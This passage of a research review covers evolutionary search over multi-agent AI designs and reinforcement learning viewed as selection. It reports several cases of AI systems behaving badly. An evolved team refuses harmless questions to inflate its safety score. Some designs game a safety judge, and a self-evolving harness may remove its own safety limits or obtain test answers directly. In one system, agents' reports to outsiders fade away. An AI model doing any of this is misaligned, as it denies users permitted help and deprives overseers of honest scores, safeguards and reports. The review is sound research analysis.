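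A cheat in the pot game left more copies because it ended up with more points than its teammates. The agents in these teams earn no points, and the program never ranks them against one another, so an agent that kept its best findings to itself would lower the team's score and gain nothing.

A useless member can still survive if its teammates are good, just as copying team A also copied its cheat. EvoMAS counters this by lowering a design's score for the tokens and time it uses, so dropping an idle agent can raise the score slightly. Some of its evolved designs cut the number of agents by about 70%. Crossover comes closest to copying members separately, because it can move one agent's instructions into another team. But the new team is scored as a whole, so those instructions spread only if the whole design does well.

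One baseline in the EvoMAS comparison is EvoAgent. According to Hu, Zhang and colleagues, it starts with a single agent, uses mutation and crossover to produce a population of specialists, and combines their outputs by a fixed rule. It does not evolve the connections between agents or choose a different model for each role. This limits its ability to discover a useful division of labour, and it could end up with strong agents that all make the same mistakes. Even so, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet playing all the agents, EvoAgent scored 48.2% on the reasoning puzzles, while EvoMAS scored 44.5%. EvoMAS did better in all the other comparisons that gave both methods the same model.

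Another system named *EvoMAS* (Xu, Ke and colleagues, 2026) appeared in May 2026. It uses reinforcement learning to train a small network that chooses agents from a fixed list at each stage of a task. The network learns from whether the whole task succeeded, but the system isn't evolutionary because it doesn't breed designs.

### When the whole design games its score

The GRAFT designs that learned to format their answers correctly adapted harmlessly to the scoring program. The same selection pressure can also produce a design that earns a high score without doing what the engineer wanted.

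Rosser and Foerster (2025) documented such a case in *AgentBreeder* when they scored designs on both ability and safety. Their program groups similar designs into clusters and breeds from the designs that no other design in their cluster beats on both scores. For example, if three designs were in the same cluster, it would keep one that scores 80 for ability and 50 for safety and another that scores 70 and 60, but drop a third that scores 65 and 55, because the second beats it on both.

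Rosser and Foerster ran the search three times, each time with a different test of ability. For safety, a language model judged the teams' responses to prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. The table shows the design with the best combined score from each search, after they excluded designs that gamed the safety test. The best hand-made design scored 40.8% for safety, and the most helpful one 87.2% for helpfulness.

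| Ability tested | Ability of best hand-made design | Ability of evolved design | Safety of evolved design | Helpfulness of evolved design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 78.0% | 62.0% | 86.0% | 83.6% |
| General knowledge | 81.6% | 84.0% | 84.4% | 76.0% |
| Graduate-level science | 32.4% | 36.8% | 49.2% | 86.8% |

Safety rose in all three searches. In the reading search, however, the evolved design did worse on ability than six of the seven hand-made ones, so Rosser and Foerster's claim that ability stayed the same or improved doesn't hold there. Choosing a more able design for that task would mean accepting less safety.

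One design from the science search had the highest safety score in the table, 95.2%, largely because it refused to answer questions outside its field, including harmless ones. Its helpfulness score was only 49.6%. Refusing was an easy way for the whole team to do well on the safety test, and no single agent was cheating the others.

The helpfulness test revealed the problem because the search had not used it for selection. Adding it to the score would probably stop this particular trick, but designs could then adapt to that test too, and the engineer would need another one for checking.

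Rosser and Foerster also reversed the safety score to see whether the search could find unsafe designs. After ten generations, the worst design gave unsafe responses 81.6% of the time. They conclude that unsafe designs are easier to find than safe ones, since this search ran for half as long. But one of the hand-made designs gave unsafe responses 76.8% of the time, and the margins of error overlap, so the evidence for this is weak. When they selected for ability alone, safety changed little.

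EvoMAS could have a similar weakness, because a language model judges its teams without access to the correct answers and might favor a team whose answers are convincing over one whose answers are right. When Hu, Zhang and colleagues scored the teams with the correct answers instead, results improved by 1.5 to 3.4 percentage points, so the judge's choices were imperfect but usually good.

A design can also contain the code meant to restrain it. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) lets an agent rewrite its harness, the program that runs the agent and connects it to its tools. The paper warns that the agent may remove safety limits or find a way to get the test answers directly. The safeguards are therefore in parts that the agent can't edit, and the paper recommends that people review the evolved code before using it. These precautions seem wise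 for any search of this kind, since selection would tend to remove a safety check that lowers a design's score.

### One agent with the same budget

A team of agents usually uses far more computing than one agent, so beating a single agent's short attempt proves little. On SWE-Bench-Verified, EvoMAS used about 29 million tokens per bug, nearly 13 times as many as a single agent. Hu, Zhang and colleagues therefore gave single agents more computing in a comparison where the agents ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

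| Method | Tokens per bug | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 2.3 million | 33.6% |
| One agent working in a loop | 29 million | 33.6% |
| Best of six separate attempts | 24 million | 37.0% |
| Best of ten separate attempts | 40 million | 37.8% |
| EvoMAS | 29 million | 42.7% |

EvoMAS fixed about 25 more of the 500 bugs than the best of ten attempts, and used fewer tokens. Extra work did not improve the single agent's results, although in Avalon it had given a single agent most of the team's gain.

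Hu, Zhang and colleagues conclude that the gains come from the teams' structure. This is plausible, but their default designer, Claude 4 Sonnet, was a newer model than the one used for the agents. In EvoMAS, the designer read the agents' work and rewrote their instructions, while in the best-of-ten method it only chose among finished attempts. EvoMAS could also reuse designs from earlier bugs. A single agent whose instructions were rewritten in the same way might have closed part of the gap.

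A second comparison avoids the first of these problems by using Claude 4.5 Sonnet for both the designer and the agents. EvoMAS fixed 79.1% of the bugs, and a single agent with the same budget fixed 71.4%. However, the paper's appendix reports only 72.2% for EvoMAS in what seems to be the same setup, which would leave almost no advantage over the single agent.

A good design may also help less when the models are better. Rosser and Foerster repeated an ADAS-style search with newer models and found that the evolved designs had a smaller lead over the hand-made ones. Hu, Zhang and colleagues found no such decline across three versions of Claude Sonnet.

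In *Strategist*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) included cost in their comparison from the start. They used GPT-6 to write designs for much smaller models and compared these with 18 standard methods, each in six configurations. The baseline for each test was whichever of these 108 combinations had done best on training questions. Across 30 tests, the evolved designs averaged 74.7% and the baselines 74.0%, but the evolved designs cost 39% less to run, excluding the cost of the search.

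The search can be expensive. *Designing Domain-Specific Agents via Hierarchical Task Abstraction Mechanism* (2025) reports a cost of about $44 for a single 20-round search with AFlow. Cadet and colleagues spent about $4,454 on their whole collection, or less than $3 per search, using small models and short puzzles. El and colleagues calculated that a search would pay for itself, in cost per correct answer, on only two of their four tests. This took about 15,000 questions and happened only with the method that ignored earlier designs.

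### New tasks and new models

Search costs matter less if one design works for many tasks. Hu, Lu and Clune took the three best designs from their mathematics search and tested them unchanged on other tasks. On a set of school mathematics problems, the best of them scored 69.5%, compared with 43.6% for the best hand-made design. On reading, another of the three did best, scoring 71.9%, compared with 65.8% for the best hand-made design and 79.4% for a design evolved for reading. There was no clear gain on general knowledge.

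Hu, Lu and Clune also tested designs evolved with GPT-3.5 on stronger models. With Claude Sonnet, the best of three evolved designs solved 48.3% of the visual puzzles, compared with 39.3% for the best hand-made design. The other two did about as well as the hand-made design. The design that had been best with GPT-3.5, which used elaborate feedback, was the weakest of the three with Claude Sonnet. The researchers suggest that GPT-3.5 needed the extra feedback because it was poor at judging and refining its own answers.

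Evolved teams kept less of their advantage in EvoMAS, which evolved designs on one kind of reasoning puzzle and tested them on a mixture of 23 kinds. EvoMAS reports that these transferred designs retained up to 90% of the accuracy of designs evolved on the mixture. But the baseline already scored 36.9%, so the gains over it are more informative. Evolving on the mixture added 12.2 percentage points, while the transferred designs added between 0.5 and 7.2, or about a third of that gain on average.

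Ebrahimi and colleagues showed that GRAFT could search for designs with several different models, but they acknowledge that this doesn't mean a finished design would transfer from one model or task to another.

Strategist reuses team designs across tasks by storing the structure of each design in a library, without the task-specific instructions. Later searches can use a stored design as a component of a new one. On ten tests not used to build the library, it retrieved five designs, wrote new instructions for them and picked one using sample questions. With no further search, its choices averaged 81.4%, compared with 77.8% for the strongest baselines. Some of the chosen designs were much more expensive to run, including one that cost about 32 times as much as its baseline.

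Lu and colleagues also took designs evolved with small models and ran them on GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5. Accuracy rose on all ten tests with GPT-5 and on nine of ten with Gemini, usually at lower cost. A few of the gains are suspiciously large. On one set of algebra questions, accuracy with GPT-5 rose by 189%, so the strongest baseline can have answered at most about 35% correctly. GPT-5 should have done much better than that, so the baseline may have failed for a simpler reason, such as giving answers in the wrong format.

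## Which of these methods select teams in the strict sense

In the broad sense, team-level selection covers any procedure that copies teams, or members drawn from them, according to a joint score. In the stricter sense used in biology, teams themselves must leave descendants. Searches over team designs are easier to classify than most of the other methods because they breed from the designs that score best as teams, much as Muir bred from whole cages of hens. Most of these searches meet the strict definition, as do clonal robot teams and digital organisms, but mixed robot teams and the Capture the Flag agents do not. OpenAI Five and Avalon-M1 each trained a single network, which raises the question of whether reinforcement learning is selection at all.

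### Three conditions

Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's theory to three conditions. Individuals differ, some kinds survive and reproduce more than others, and fitness is heritable. He pointed out that the same conditions can apply to whole populations, or to anything else that varies, reproduces and passes on its traits. For teams, they become:

1. Teams must differ.
2. Their differences must affect which teams get copied.
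3. New teams must resemble the ones they came from.

Lewontin required only a correlation between parents and offspring, whatever the mechanism. Teams can therefore pass on their traits through written instructions or network weights as well as genes.

The third condition distinguishes the cases best. If the trainer in the pot game copies teams A and B whole, team A's offspring have three contributors each and team B's have one. If it picks members from winning teams and mixes them in a common pool, every new team has about 2.2 contributors on average, whichever teams its members came from. Contributors become more common either way, but team A has descendants that resemble it only if the trainer copies whole teams.

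Philosophers of biology make a similar distinction between measuring a group's success by the individual offspring it leaves and measuring it by the new groups it leaves. Team-level selection of mixed robot teams counts as group selection by the first measure but not by the second, because the ten robots in a new team usually had parents from about ten different teams.

### The nine cases compared

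| Case | What gets a score | What the program copies or updates | How alike the members are | Do new teams inherit an old team's make-up? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging robots | Single robots or whole teams | Genomes | Clones or strangers | Yes if clonal, no if mixed |
| Cooperative coevolution | The team that a candidate joins | Candidates for each role | Different, by role | Partly |
| Digital organisms | In Avida, the group's resources; in DISHTINY, nothing | One founding cell | Nearly clones | Yes |
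| Capture the Flag | Team results, turned into individual ratings | Single agents | Different agents | No |
| Cleanup and Harvest | Each player's points and the group's total | Policies and shared reward networks, separately | Different policies, one reward network | Only the reward network |
| AlphaStar league | Each agent's own matches | Each agent's weights | Different roles and weights | No |
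| OpenAI Five | Each hero's reward, mixed with the team's average | One network | Clones playing different heroes | No separate lines of teams |
| Avalon-M1 | The whole team | One network | Clones with different instructions | Disputed |
| Design search | The whole team | The design | Alike or different | Usually |

Clonal robot teams pass the test even when the algorithm picks individual robots, because every robot in a new team gets a copy of the winner's genome. The test depends on what happens to the teams, whatever the programmer intended. It also can't identify a single "true" level of selection here, since the individual robots in clonal teams also meet the same three conditions.

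Cooperative coevolution partly meets the strict definition. Teams competing to fill one role differ only in that role, and the best candidate joins the next round's teams as a representative. A single line of teams therefore improves one role at a time, but it has no rival lines to compete with. The version that shuffles every population doesn't preserve even a single line.

The Capture the Flag program came close to selecting clonal teams, since it scored each agent by how well a pair of its copies would do. But it only estimated those results, and the teams that actually played lasted only one game.

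In their experiments with the games Cleanup and Harvest, Wang and colleagues describe policies as the lower-level units of evolution and reward networks as the higher-level ones. They evolved the two separately so that a reward network would not become too closely fitted to particular policies. A successful group therefore passes on only its shared reward network, so the network meets the strict test for selection but the group of five players does not.

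Among the design searches, ADAS is doubtful because it keeps every design in its archive, so a good design leaves more descendants only if the language model imitates it. AFlow and GRAFT more clearly select teams in the strict sense because they favour high-scoring designs as parents. The Pittsburgh approach to rule sets and the evolutionary half of MERL, which are not in the table, also qualify more clearly than ADAS because they copy whole teams.

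### How a behaviour spreads inside one network

OpenAI Five and Avalon don't keep a population of networks from which to breed. But a single network can contain competing behaviours, each of which accounts for some share of its choices. A player that contributes to the pot 30% of the time has two, with shares of 0.3 and 0.7. Biologists describe how such shares change in a population with the replicator equation:

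dx/dt = x (f − f̄)

Here x is a behaviour's share, f is its payoff, and f̄ is the average payoff of all behaviours, weighted by their shares. A behaviour with an above-average payoff spreads, and for a given advantage, it spreads faster the more common it already is.

To compare this with reinforcement learning, take the simplest network, which gives each behaviour i an adjustable number yᵢ, called a logit. The softmax formula turns the logits into shares:

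xᵢ = exp(yᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(yⱼ)

Policy gradient methods adjust the logits to raise the average payoff. The ordinary and "natural" versions do so at different rates:

Ordinary gradient: dyᵢ/dt = xᵢ (fᵢ − f̄)

Natural gradient: dyᵢ/dt = fᵢ − f̄

The ordinary version contains the extra factor xᵢ because changing a rare behaviour's logit hardly affects the average payoff. The natural version cancels this factor because it measures a step by how much it changes the agent's behaviour rather than the logits.

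For any change in the logits, the shares change by

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ (dyᵢ/dt − Σⱼ xⱼ dyⱼ/dt)

With the natural gradient, the sum is zero because advantages over the average average to zero, which leaves the replicator equation. With the ordinary gradient, the extra factor remains. Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019) show in *Neural Replicator Dynamics* that this factor slows learning most when one behaviour dominates.

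Suppose one behaviour has a payoff of 2 and the other has a payoff of 1. If the better one has a share of 0.01, the average payoff is 1.01, and the better behaviour's advantage over that average is 0.99. Under the replicator equation, its share grows at a rate of 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099. Under the ordinary gradient, the rate is about 0.0002, one fiftieth as large.

| Share of the better behaviour | Growth under the natural gradient | Growth under the ordinary gradient |
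|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0099 | 0.0002 |
| 10% | 0.09 | 0.016 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 0.016 |

At the same learning rate, the better behaviour takes nearly 12 times as long to grow from 1% to 50% under the ordinary gradient. A higher learning rate would speed up the whole process, but rare behaviours would still lag.

Hennes and colleagues showed the effect in a coin-matching game. The opponent played heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails for the rest, and the learner gained a point for matching and lost one otherwise. The learner could see what every choice would have earned. A learner using an algorithm equivalent to a step-by-step version of the replicator equation adapted quickly after the switch. A learner using the ordinary gradient had almost stopped playing tails by then, and it recovered slowly. When the researchers added a third choice that always lost, the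 ordinary gradient's shortfall against the best fixed choice grew in proportion to the length of the game.

The ordinary gradient gives less noisy updates than the replicator equation when an agent learns only from the actions it tries. To follow the replicator equation, the agent has to give extra weight to rare actions, so a single trial of an action it chooses 1% of the time is weighted by 100. *Interpolating Between Softmax Policy Gradient and Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Morrill, Bowling and colleagues, 2022) shows that this correction cancels out in the ordinary gradient.

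The replicator equation also keeps the ratio between equally successful behaviours constant, whereas the ordinary gradient may not. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) proves that under the ordinary gradient, if two behaviours tie for the highest payoff, the ratio keeps shifting towards the more common one. That behaviour's success then depends partly on how common it was at the start.

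These results describe idealised learners. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* matches the natural gradient only at a network's output, and in a deep network, a change made for one situation can alter behaviour in others. The replicator equation also assumes smooth change, and *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) treats it as the limit of learning rules whose steps shrink towards zero. *A potentialization algorithm for games with applications to multi-agent learning* (2026) describes three simplifications that lead from Q-learning, another common method, to the replicator equation: continuous time, little experimentation, and averages in place of random fluctuations.

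### Is reinforcement learning a kind of selection?

It can be called selection because behaviours vary, compete for a share of an agent's choices, and persist if they earn more. *Stochastic evolution in populations of ideas* takes this literally and models an agent's ideas as a small population whose members are born and die. An idea can go extinct in this model, whereas a softmax share can become tiny but never reaches zero in finite time.

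Barzdukas and colleagues produced what looks very much like selection inside one language model. They trained a small model to answer as one of two characters, each about half the time. "Alice" answered questions labelled A correctly and refused those labelled B, while "Bob" did the reverse. They then rewarded correct answers to A questions only. The model came to answer as Alice almost every time, and its accuracy on B questions fell from 40% to zero, although the A and B questions differed only in their labels.

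Avalon's training has similar features. Zarov and colleagues write that the shared weights function "like a gene pool", because training reinforces the roles that succeed. For most tasks, the program compares 16 teams and discards the group if they all score the same, because there are no differences to learn from. For tasks such as growing wealth, it uses a formula that, at one setting, gives each team an advantage equal to its wealth divided by the group's average wealth, minus one. This is the rate at which a type with the same relative fitness would grow in a discrete-time version of the replicator equation. Avalon used a different setting, which reduces the effect of very large wins.

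The case against is that no team has offspring. Fernando, Szathmáry and Husbands (2012), in *Selectionist and evolutionary approaches to brain function*, separate two meanings of selection that people often confuse. The broad one comes from George Price, whose equation splits the change in an average trait into a part due to selection and a part due to everything else:

w̄ Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

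Here z is the trait and w is fitness, which doesn't have to involve reproduction. The covariance, Cov, is positive when things with more of the trait tend to be fitter. Price thought the equation could describe choosing a radio station as well as evolution. Fernando and colleagues accept that reinforcement learning is selection in this sense.

Darwinian evolution, as the biologist John Maynard Smith defined it, requires units that multiply, pass on their traits and vary. Fire multiplies but doesn't build up adaptations, because different kinds of fire don't each produce more of their own kind. Borgstede (2024), in *Behavioral selection in structured populations*, similarly objects to treating behaviours as the units of selection, because behaviours, unlike individuals, don't reproduce or die. He still uses Price's equation to describe learning, by treating each individual as its own offspring.

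The objection seems right for Avalon under the strict test. Its teams differ, and their scores affect what later teams do. But every team in a batch helps update the same weights, which all later teams use. All later teams are therefore equally related to any given earlier team, so there is no way to check whether better parents have better offspring. *A generalized Price equation for fuzzy set-mappings* (Borgstede, 2025) allows parenthood to come in degrees, which might let one call all the earlier teams partial parents. Avalon would then be an example of selection in a broader sense, but it would still not have separate lines of teams.

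The distinction matters in practice. Fernando and colleagues argue that copying between competing candidates makes search more powerful when the candidates cover only a small part of a large search space. A population can also keep an unusual team for later, while an update to Avalon's network changes all its future teams at once.

### Why a slacker isn't necessarily a cheat

In a mixed population under individual-level selection, a cheat spreads because it outscores its teammates and leaves more copies. This can't happen in Avalon because the specialists all run on the same weights and receive the team's reward, so one that contributes little can't outscore its teammates or leave more copies than they do.

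Slacking may spread through what biologists call hitchhiking, in which a useless or harmful gene spreads because it sits next to a useful one. Refusing B questions spread this way because it was part of a character that did well on A questions. Idleness in a winning Avalon team can also spread this way, because training reinforces the idle member's words along with everyone else's. Comparisons between teams should eventually reduce idleness if it lowers scores, but if it doesn't, the reward does not discourage it. A training formula can also favour idleness directly, as it did in Zhang and colleagues' pair of agents.

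Shared weights alone don't rule out selfish behaviour. In the pot game without reward sharing, every copy of a network learns to keep its point, so selfish behaviour spreads even though no member outbreeds another. Tracking which behaviours spread explains this case better than looking for a cheat among the members.

The equations also suggest that a habit may be hard to restore once training has nearly eliminated it. Avalon's main training rule is a variant of the ordinary gradient, and in two of the three safety tests, reports to people outside the team had become rare or disappeared. If engineers start rewarding these reports only then, they may return slowly, because the model will seldom produce one to reward. It would probably be easier to reward reporting from the start, while the model still does it often.
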